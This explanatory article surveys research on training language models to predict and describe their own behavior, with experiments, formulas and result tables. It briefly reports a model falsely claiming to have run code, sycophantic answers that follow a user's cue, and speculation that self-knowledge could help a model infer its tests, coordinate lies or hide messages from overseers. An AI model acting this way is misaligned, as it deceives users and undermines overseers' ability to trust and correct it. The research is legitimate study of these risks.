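# Training language models to predict, describe and assess their own behavior

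## What is self-assessment in a language model, and why does it need training?

Self-assessment in a language model means the model's answers to questions about itself: what it would reply to a given prompt, what drives its decisions, how training changed it, whether it can do a task, and whether it did the last one properly. These answers are called self-reports. Chatbots give self-reports fluently but often get them wrong. Since at least 2022, researchers have tried to improve them by measuring what a model does and then training it to give self-reports that match the measurements.

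### Models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculations that depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To produce a reply, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so the answer to a question about what a model "would do" is often the rate at which it gives a particular kind of reply.

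Developers set the weights in stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pretraining, they feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering as an assistant. Post-training gives it that habit. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Pretraining uses far more text than supervised fine-tuning. Šekrst (2026) reports in *Who Put the I in AI?* that OLMo 2, an openly documented model, was pretrained on four trillion tokens, while its supervised fine-tuning text had about 0.65 billion.

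Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experiments on self-assessment train a LoRA adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adding to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. Some of the GPT-3 matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted are 12,288 × 12,288. Each holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter with r = 4 has about 98,000 to train. In their GPT-3 setup, the file saved for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Removing the adapter restores that model, which is useful for studying self-assessment because a researcher can compare what the model did before training with what it does and reports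 afterwards.

A model can memorize its training examples, so a good score on them would show little. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data, which they keep out of training. What the test shows depends on how much the held-out data differ from the training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on six datasets and tested them on six others, but used the same questions for both. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions was then asked to predict the second character of its continuation of a list of animals. This tested the models on new prompts but not on new kinds of question.

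### Five questions and how to check the answers

Grading a self-report requires a label, which researchers get by running the model and measuring what it does. They call this label behavioral ground truth.

The simplest self-report is a self-prediction, a statement about what the model would do on a particular prompt. Binder and colleagues asked models whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be odd or even, then compared the predictions with what the same models wrote in a separate conversation. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, adding a short misleading statement to a school arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted no change. A self-report can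 also concern a disposition, a tendency across many situations that researchers measure as a rate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would abandon a correct exam answer when a user pushed back.

Finding out what caused a model's decision takes an experiment. Zeng and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a word problem about a 360-piece puzzle that two people complete at six pieces a minute. The prompt asked for the time in hours and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction and answered "1" all five times. The researchers then deleted one part of the prompt at a time. All five answers changed when they deleted the request for hours, but none changed when they deleted the instruction to give a smaller number. Yet when asked which part of the prompt mattered most, the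 model named that instruction.

Developers can also ask a model what its training changed. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of choices that all favor the riskier gamble, without ever using the word "risk", and then asks whether it has become more or less cautious. The developer can check the answer by comparing the model's choices on the same gambles before and after fine-tuning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models could sometimes describe a policy they had learned only implicitly, and notes that training can improve this ability.

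A model's ability to do a task is easy to check when the task has a clear pass mark. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked each model for its probability of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before it attempted anything, and separately had it attempt the tasks.

Whether a model did a task properly is a question about the past, and the record of the conversation is often enough to answer it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.6-27B claimed to have run a piece of code when it had run nothing, and repeated the claim when the user followed up.

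Checking a model's self-descriptions against its behavior has limits. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a model can correctly predict its own behavior from general knowledge of how language models behave, without access to its own workings. The puzzle experiment shows which words in the prompt changed the answer, but not what happened inside the network. For some questions, such as whether a model suffers, nobody has a measurement to use as the label.

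### Calibration and skill

Many self-reports are probabilities, which can be checked for calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. Suppose a model gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. It is calibrated at that level if it solves about 70 of them, and overconfident by 30 points if it solves 40. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in AI agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks.

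Calibration also applies to self-predictions that have no right or wrong answer. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked to name an animal. If the model is calibrated, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its reply 70% of the time, because "a" is the second letter of both "cat" and "bat".

Calibration on its own is a weak virtue. A model that solves 22% of tasks and says "22%" before every one of them is perfectly calibrated, and useless for deciding which tasks to give it. The reverse also happens: every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* was overconfident, yet most of them separated the tasks they could solve from the ones they could not better than chance would. (A reward for stated confidence has to pay best for the honest number, which is what a proper scoring rule does.)

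Yes-or-no answers have their own trap. Suppose that edits to a prompt change a model's answer only 5% of the time. By replying "no change" to everything, the model scores 95% without telling one edit from another. Zeng and colleagues correct for this with a skill score:

skill = s − b

Here s is the average score of the model's self-reports, and b is the score of a dummy predictor, which uses the overall pattern of the model's behavior and ignores the individual prompt. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the dummy always gives the most common answer. For probabilities, it gives the average. For free-text tasks, Zeng and colleagues set b to zero. The model that always says "no change" gets 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. A model whose answers change half the time and that predicts the changes with 70% accuracy gets 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, although its raw score is 25 points lower.

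Raw scores also overstate how accurate probability answers are. Zeng and colleagues score these answers by 1 − (r − g)², where r is the reported probability and g is the measured rate. On one question from a test of social bias, Claude Opus 4.7 reported a 60% chance of matching the official answer, then missed it in all five runs. Its score was still 1 − (0.6 − 0)² = 0.64.

Of 18 models without special training, the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached an aggregate skill of +0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of +1, but some types of question have a lower maximum. On a yes-or-no question, the dummy is right at least half the time, so skill cannot exceed 0.5. On a probability question scored with the squared-error formula, it cannot exceed 0.25. The result is therefore modest, but better than it looks against a maximum of +1.

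### Why ordinary training may not teach it

One explanation for the poor performance is that in the text models learn from, questions about "you" are nearly always answered by someone other than the model, such as a character in a novel, a person in an interview, or another company's chatbot. The forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that a model learns to give the answer those speakers would give, and so might never learn to introspect even if it could. The post's example is that models fail to say how many tokens a sentence contains, though they receive the sentence as tokens. A commenter doubted the example because they saw little in training that would make a model count tokens exactly.

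Šekrst traced some of these borrowed answers to their source. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, an older pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues. The model is trained to reproduce these dialogues, which stay the same however it behaves. In preference training, which comes next, annotators (or a model that imitates them) choose the better of two replies. They cannot see the model's internal states, and comparing two replies does not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Šekrst argues that nothing in this process would detect a false self-description.

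When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the finished one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 said no in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. A model this small is weak evidence about today's leading assistants, but the example shows that training can give a model a self-description that depends on how the question is worded.

Nobody can check what a model says about its own consciousness. What it says about its behavior can be checked, but ordinary training mostly doesn't do this. Blandfort and Pawar write that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They offer this as a reason why the self-descriptions they collected fit AI assistants in general about as well as they fit the model speaking. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* similarly suggests that standard post-training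 rewards accuracy about the outside world but not about the model itself. Both papers propose a likely cause, but neither includes an experiment that isolates it.

There are reasons to think the incentive is weak rather than absent. Reinforcement learning on hard questions can reward a model for noticing that it does not know something, as the forum post concedes, because admitting ignorance scores better than inventing an answer. Pretraining also gives base models well-calibrated probabilities for the next token, though Binder and colleagues caution that this does not make them calibrated about whether they know the answer to a question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that some self-prediction arose from fine-tuning that included no questions about the model itself. After Qwen3-8B was trained to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words from a list of 50, it became more accurate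 at predicting its first or second word. However, its output was restricted to those 50 words, and a learned link between prompt and word could produce the same result without any self-knowledge.

Self-assessment training adds a check of the model's statements about itself against its behavior. Researchers run the model, record what it does, and use the record as the example answer in supervised fine-tuning or to set the reward in reinforcement learning.

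### What accurate self-reports would be good for

Binder and colleagues admit that there is no practical point in asking a model questions like "odd or even?", since anyone can run the model and look. Asking would be useful in cases that are hard to run. Blandfort and Pawar note that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks involving tools and several parties take a lot of resources to set up. An auditor would like to ask the model about these cases instead, but cannot check its answers there. The approach therefore depends on accuracy carrying over from labeled questions to unlabeled ones.

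A more everyday use of self-assessment is deciding when to rely on a model. An agent that could estimate its chances of success could use that estimate to decide whether to spend more effort on a task or pass it to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared predicted with actual success on command-line tasks and found that GLM-5.2 overestimated itself by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On these figures, the smaller model has more reason to ask for help but is less likely to recognize when it needs it.

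Some researchers also hope that models will answer honestly about their own states, including any that would matter morally. The AI company Anthropic already interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. Binder and colleagues think that training on checkable questions might eventually make such answers more trustworthy. Šekrst sets a stricter test, under which a statement counts as evidence of a state only if the state helped to produce it. Šekrst holds that trained denials of consciousness fail this test as badly as trained claims of consciousness.

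Better self-knowledge could also help a model work against its overseers. Binder and colleagues suggest, for example, that it might infer how its developers test it, tell lies consistent with those of another copy of itself, or hide messages that only it can read. The models they trained did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies or hiding messages. Zeng and colleagues describe a more immediate danger that doesn't require the model to scheme. An auditor can use a self-report to learn why the model refused a harmful request, but an attacker can use the same report to write one it won't refuse.

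## How is a model trained to predict its own answers?

Self-predictions are the easiest self-reports to train, because running the model gives the correct answer. Binder and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024 and called it self-prediction training. They ran a model on a prompt, recorded one fact about its reply, and fine-tuned the model to state that fact when asked how it would have replied.

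### From a prompt to a training example

One prompt asks for the next country in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". All three names have four letters, but so do Togo, Cuba and Mali, so general knowledge isn't enough to predict which country a particular model will pick. The researchers ran the model at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable token, and it replied "Togo". They then extracted a property of this reply, in this case its second character, "o". Next, they wrote a hypothetical question asking the model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. This question and the target answer "o" form one training example, which doesn't include the word "Togo".

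In symbols, let M(P) be the model's reply to a prompt P, let f be the property, and let q(f, P) be the hypothetical question. The training pair is then

q(f, P) → f(M(P))

To test the trained model M₁, the researchers take a prompt that was not in the training set and check whether

M₁(q(f, P)) = f(M₁(P))

The two questions go in separate conversations, so the model cannot look up its own reply. The right-hand side uses the trained model's replies because fine-tuning changes them slightly.

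Besides the odd-or-even question, the properties include whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would be B or D. Others are closer to what an auditor might want to know, such as whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. One prompt is about whether to charge customers for software updates, with option A in favor and option B against. A model that picks A should answer "yes" when asked whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. The model still predicts only a single choice, not how much it favors wealth in general.

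The hypothetical question asks for a property of the reply, such as its second character, because "Togo" would then be a wrong answer. If the question asked for the reply itself, the model could ignore the "suppose you were asked" part, answer the original prompt with "Togo" and be right without showing that it can predict its own answers.

Binder and colleagues also did not allow chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. They suspected that basic introspection doesn't depend on it and left the question to later work. *Me, Myself, and π* also bans chain-of-thought in its tests and gives a more practical reason. A model allowed to reason first could write out its reply, "Togo", and then predict "o" accurately just by reading the letters.

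### How much accuracy improved

Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples from six training datasets, which they chose because different models tend to respond to them differently. The baseline was the score from always guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training, GPT-4o's average accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and the older GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. These averages mix yes-or-no questions with questions that have many possible answers, such as naming a word, so 49.4% is a better result than it would be if every question were yes-or-no. Still, on some properties the trained GPT-4o did not beat the baseline.

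The models in that experiment are now old, but the result held up in 2026 when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four openly available models from different families. They again used 30,000 examples, each with one prompt and one question about the model's next response, and tested the models on categories of behavior left out of training.

| Model | Always guessing the commonest answer | Before training | After training |
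| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Before self-prediction training, Qwen scored below its baseline, Llama barely above, and DeepSeek 24 points above. After training, all four models were between 26 and 33 points above their baselines, so the models that began worst gained the most. A model's improvement is therefore a poor guide to how good it ends up. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that newer models learn the skill better than GPT-4o did, since accuracy depends heavily on which properties a test contains.

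Even if a model predicts its own answers more accurately than it would by always guessing the most common one, it might only have learned a rule about itself, such as "I repeat the last item in the list", which any capable outsider could learn too. Binder and colleagues checked for this by training other models on the same records, and those models predicted the first model's answers less accurately than it did.

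### The self-simulation hypothesis

Binder and colleagues speculate that a trained model first computes what it would reply and then examines the result, without writing anything in between. They call this self-simulation. In their example, the model is given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. A language model processes text in layers, each working on the results of the one before. On this hypothesis, the earlier layers do roughly what they would do for the sentence alone and arrive at "Fuji". Later layers then extract the second letter, and the model writes only "u".

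The hypothesis would explain why the training works so well. A model already has to compute "Fuji" to complete the sentence, so fine-tuning only has to connect that result to a new question. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that their own gains came from training the model to report a property already present in its activations (the values that pass between layers). They present this as an interpretation because they didn't examine the models' internals. The hypothesis would also explain why the same training barely improved their models' descriptions of their general tendencies. No single pass through the network computes a rate across many situations, so training has no existing result to connect to the question.

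Some evidence for self-simulation comes from calibration. The training examples contained only the model's most probable reply at temperature 0, not how likely the alternatives were. Binder and colleagues then sampled replies and self-predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1, which allows less probable replies, and compared the two distributions. For Llama 70B, on second characters in the animals task, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. The predictions also tracked the second and third most likely behaviors. Binder and colleagues infer that the model simulates its whole range of possible replies. Llama improved less on other properties, though GPT-4o did well on several.

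### Why long outputs defeated the method

The trained models could not predict everything about their replies. GPT-4o failed to predict the third word of its output. Models also struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and could not tell whether their answers would be biased toward an opinion. Binder and colleagues suggest that these predictions are difficult because they require reasoning through several steps without writing them down.

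Self-simulation would explain the story case. A model makes one full pass through its layers for each token of a reply, so predicting a property of the first word means reproducing the result of about one pass. But if the main character's name first appears fifty tokens into the story, it may depend on the forty-nine tokens before it, and a model that must answer at once cannot run fifty passes within one.

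A person can answer some questions of this kind without replaying anything. In the discussion under the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one commenter gave the example of a model that dislikes violent films. If the model had any summary of its own tastes, it should be able to predict, without writing the review, that it would review a slasher film negatively. For this reason, the commenter considered longer replies the better test of introspection. A member of Binder's team agreed about longer replies but doubted the example, because an outsider who had read enough of the model's reviews could make the same prediction.

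Some evidence suggests that models can predict how a long output will end if the question about it is simple. *Me, Myself, and π* gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. The researchers recorded how a model divided its probability between the options after reasoning at length, then asked it to predict that division without reasoning. They also collected its immediate answers to the dilemmas. Without special training, GPT-5.2 made predictions that were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. However, the distance measure (Kullback–Leibler divergence) heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model would also score better if it merely became more cautious when asked about its future answers, so hedging may explain part of the result.

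### Simulation or a rephrased question?

Critics in the forum discussion suggested a simpler explanation: fine-tuning may only teach the model to ignore the hypothetical wording and read the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" Answering then takes ordinary two-step reasoning. Language models can already name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which is not usually called introspection. On this account, a model would predict itself better than other models do because it would be answering nearly the same question twice.

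Binder's team conceded that the words "if you were asked" may not matter and that the mechanism could be simple. But they argued that the two kinds of fact differ, because the name of Clinton's mother follows from text that any model could have read, while the country a particular model will choose does not. They also argued that people learn about themselves in a similar way. For example, someone can imagine standing at the lever in the trolley problem, notice what they would do, and draw a conclusion about their values.

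The calibration result could also come from a model that reads the hypothetical as a rephrased question. On each run, the model would pick a country and report a letter, and over 20 runs the letters would match the distribution of its usual answers. A commenter compared the model to a black box that returns random integers. One can find out how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without knowing how it works. Rephrasing would be a weaker explanation if the model could state the whole distribution in a single answer, but Binder and colleagues did not train for that.

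Another commenter asked why accuracy was so low if the model only has to run the query and report on the result. The reporting step may be to blame, at least for questions about letters, since a model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. But questions about whether an answer is odd or even, or whether it is wealth-seeking, involve no spelling, so this can't be the full explanation.

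*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, which can be used to state the disagreement exactly. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must form a representation about its other representations. The paper compares the second condition to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. A model that computes "Togo" and then takes its second letter has used its own answer, but it need not represent "Togo" as something it was about to say.

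Both accounts could therefore be right about what the model does. For someone who only wants correct predictions, the mechanism matters mainly because it determines where the predictions will fail, and both accounts imply that they are prone to fail when the reply takes many steps to produce.

### Self-prediction learned from answers alone

In the first-word experiment from *Me, Myself, and π*, Qwen3-8B got better at predicting the arbitrary words it had learned to produce, although its training included no questions about itself. The researchers asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" It could not have worked out the answers from general knowledge of how AI assistants talk, because the words were random.

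A learned link between prompt and word could still explain the result, because the question asks for the reply itself. Binder and colleagues designed their properties to prevent this shortcut. A model that ignored the words "my first word" could pass. Asking it to predict another model's first word would help test this. If it gave the same word, it would have learned nothing about itself.

The researchers describe the result as a learned association, in which the answer to a prompt becomes the answer to questions about that prompt. They propose that models' existing ability to predict themselves arose in the same way. That would fit the head start that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B had in the 2026 replication, as well as the results of another test in *Me, Myself, and π*. In that test, ten models without self-prediction training had to name one of the first few words of their reply to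 a creative-writing prompt. Their accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. However, many replies open with the same few words, and the results don't include a score for always guessing the most common one.

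## Can a model be trained to say what drives its decisions?

A model can correctly predict its answer without being able to say why it will give that answer. To get training labels for the reasons, researchers change the prompt, the model's preferences or its internal activations and record the effect on the output. They then train the model to report that effect.

### Testing a stated reason

An explanation implies predictions about other cases. If a model says that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income, a higher income should change the decision, and a different first name should not. A stated reason is counterfactually faithful if changing the part of the input it cites changes the answer as the model said it would.

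The arithmetic problem on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answer from 623 to 622 shows how the test works. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, or 498, so together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note in parentheses giving Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" as 497. Both models predicted that their answer would stay the same, explaining that they would disregard the note and calculate from the stated relationship. When they solved the problem, both noticed the contradiction but usually used the weight in the note instead of the one they had calculated.

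Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason, but it switched to 622 in only three of ten runs, so its prediction counted as correct. All three models had described what a careful solver would do, but only Claude usually did it. A sensible-sounding explanation can pass the test by luck, so a fair test needs many cases, including some where the model does not behave sensibly.

A simpler test is to add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) recommend combining this test with other measures of what caused the answer, because reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful.

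### Reporting hidden preferences

If a model says that it prefers large condos, it may only be repeating what most people prefer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by first giving their models random preferences. They set up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker took the option with the higher score:

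score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and o is the option's value on it, rescaled so that square feet and ceiling heights are comparable. The weights were random, so Macbeth might well prefer a small condo with low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. These 5,000 examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

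To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a decision as a decision-maker such as Macbeth and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so general knowledge of what people like explains little of the result.

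Up to this point, the models had not been trained to report on themselves. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned them on accurate reports for 50 of the decision-makers, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the two halves swapped. They also tested whether the training helped the models report preferences that nobody had taught them. This test used 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and the researchers estimated the weights from the models' own choices.

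| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences taught by fine-tuning | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| The model's existing preferences, in new kinds of choice | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a report may be quite wrong about a single attribute.

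The results for new kinds of choice are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because those weights were not random. A model could guess what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal and use the same guess to choose and to report. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. The prompt asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute "on a scale from -100 to 100", without explaining what a negative number meant. A model that strongly favors quiet vacuum cleaners might report +80 for noise to indicate that noise is important, although its choices imply −80. A few dozen examples would teach it the convention and raise the correlation without improving its self-knowledge.

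Plunkett and colleagues also raise the possibility that learning the preferences taught the models to state them without introspecting. They take no position on whether their models introspect.

### Turning prompt edits into training data

Zeng and colleagues built a pipeline that needs no implanted preferences. It takes questions from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four that supply their benchmark, and produces labeled examples in five steps:

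1. An auxiliary model, Claude Opus 4.5, breaks a problem into elements such as key facts, unstated assumptions and the required answer format.
2. It proposes some edits meant to change the target model's answer and others meant to leave it alone. Its instructions ask for deceptive cases, such as a harmless-looking edit that changes the answer.
3. The target model answers the original and edited prompts several times.
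4. If an edit doesn't have the intended effect, the auxiliary model sees the target's responses and tries again. The pipeline discards edits that never work.
5. What the target model did becomes the label.

One source question defines an operation on the integers, a\*b = a + b + 1, and asks for its identity element, which is −1. An edit that replaced "+ 1" with "− 1" changed the correct answer to 1, and Qwen3-8B switched from option C to B. Another edit added an important-sounding instruction to check first that the operation always gives an integer, and Qwen still chose C. Any model that can do the algebra could predict the first result, but the second depends more on how Qwen reacts to a distracting instruction.

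The revision step matters because the auxiliary model was poor at predicting the target, Qwen3-8B. Its first edits changed the target's answers too rarely on knowledge tests and too often on open-ended questions. Three rounds of feedback corrected most of the imbalance.

The records provide labels for nine question formats. For Llama-3.1-8B, this came to between 1,088 and 1,275 training examples per format. Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter, with this reward for each answer:

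R = 0.5 + accuracy, if the answer has the requested format

R = 0, otherwise

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For probabilities, accuracy is the benchmark's squared-error score. If an edit always changes the model's answer and the model predicts an 80% chance that it will, the reward is 0.5 + (1 − 0.2²) = 1.46. When the task is to write an edit that changes the answer, the model gets accuracy points only if the edit works, and more points for smaller edits. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16.

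Most labels describe the model as it was before this training, which saves a lot of computation. The adapter changes the model's behavior only slightly, and when Zeng and colleagues periodically recomputed the labels during training, they found no significant difference in performance.

### Gains and their limits

Training on all nine formats together raised the average skill score of all three models. A score of zero matches a dummy predictor that ignores the individual prompt. Llama-3.1-8B went from −0.007 to +0.092, Qwen3-8B from +0.108 to +0.120, and GPT-OSS-20B from +0.080 to +0.127. Qwen's gain is no larger than the margin of error on its starting score. The table breaks the scores down by format.

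| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.068 → −0.089 | +0.082 → −0.027 |
| How likely is this edit to change your output? | −0.110 → −0.015 | −0.069 → −0.073 | −0.048 → −0.040 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | −0.058 → +0.112 | +0.073 → +0.111 | +0.055 → +0.074 |
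| Which part of the prompt affects your output most? | −0.026 → −0.018 | +0.030 → +0.041 | +0.032 → +0.102 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.048 → +0.026 | −0.028 → −0.003 | +0.012 → −0.044 |
| How confident were you in your answer? | −0.261 → −0.097 | −0.081 → −0.056 | −0.222 → −0.034 |
| How likely is a given feature to appear in your output? | −0.116 → −0.006 | +0.050 → +0.056 | −0.103 → −0.037 |
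| What will your full output be? | +0.174 → +0.236 | +0.489 → +0.447 | +0.341 → +0.483 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer. | +0.492 → +0.591 | +0.572 → +0.642 | +0.570 → +0.661 |

Nearly all of the positive skill comes from the free-text tasks in the last two rows, where the dummy scores zero and any partial success counts as skill. Over the other seven formats, the trained models' average skill is within 0.002 of zero. Llama improved from about −0.10, but only to the dummy's level. Qwen and GPT-OSS got worse with training on the yes-or-no question about edits, the kind that GPT-5.5 and Gemini got wrong.

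The dummy is harder to beat than it sounds, because it uses the actual rate at which the model's answers change across the test set. A model might be good at telling which edits matter more and still score worse than the dummy because it misjudges how often its answers change overall. The training data could encourage that mistake, since Zeng and colleagues deliberately balanced the edits that changed the answer against those that didn't.

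Some of the improvement came from learning to give readable answers. Unreadable answers get the worst possible score, and before training, GPT-OSS sometimes ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-reports account for 88% of Qwen's gain in raw score, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's, and that readable formatting accounts for the rest.

They also trained the models on one format at a time. Llama improved on the format it was trained on in all nine cases, Qwen in seven and GPT-OSS in six. Some of the gains carried over to other formats.

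### Labels from inside the network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained much larger gains on narrower questions. In one experiment, they added a hint for a random option, such as "Hint: A", to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint and selected the data so that the answer changed in about half the cases. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

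Training raised the share of completely correct explanations from 8.9% to 83.4%. The untrained model may have scored low partly because it was unfamiliar with the expected wording, which explanations had to match exactly. A separate score for predicting whether the answer would change at all (F1, averaged over the two outcomes) rose from 44.4 to 87.0 out of 100. The untrained model had predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Always predicting a change would be right in only about half the cases, so the trained model must have been distinguishing cases where the answer would change from those where it wouldn't.

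In two other experiments, the questions were about the model's internals. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces some of its activations with activations from a run on another prompt. For example, the model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If copying in activations from "Rome is the capital of" changes the completion to "Italy", those activations influenced the answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of these replacements, and the share of its predictions that were exactly right rose from 5.0% to 64.0%.

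In the remaining experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe features, which are directions in its activations that respond to particular kinds of input. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names". The training descriptions came from an automated labeling method. On features held out of training, a judge model gave Llama's descriptions an average of 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the existing ones. The untrained model scored 40.1 even with the best of five attempts. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned more than to look up the nearest example.

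Fine-tuning changes the model, so the one giving the explanation differs from the one the labels describe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, though they also found that other models trained on the same records generally did worse. A more practical limitation for auditors is that these models answer questions about a particular hint or activation, so an auditor must already suspect it.

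### Getting the model to volunteer its reasons

It would be more convenient if a model's chain-of-thought named the real influences unprompted. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to do this. The method has five steps:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and keep the version without the cue for comparison.
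2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have the original model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely, then repeat from step 2.

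In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and said the act was minor, without mentioning that the user's opinion had determined its answer. After training, it first argued that the answer should be "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered "no". The training rewards the model for admitting that a cue influenced it, but not for resisting the cue. The model's answer was still sycophantic, but a reader could now see that from its reasoning.

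A model could game a simpler reward by admitting influence every time. Hase and Potts therefore measured both the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught (the recall) and the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate), and combined them:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

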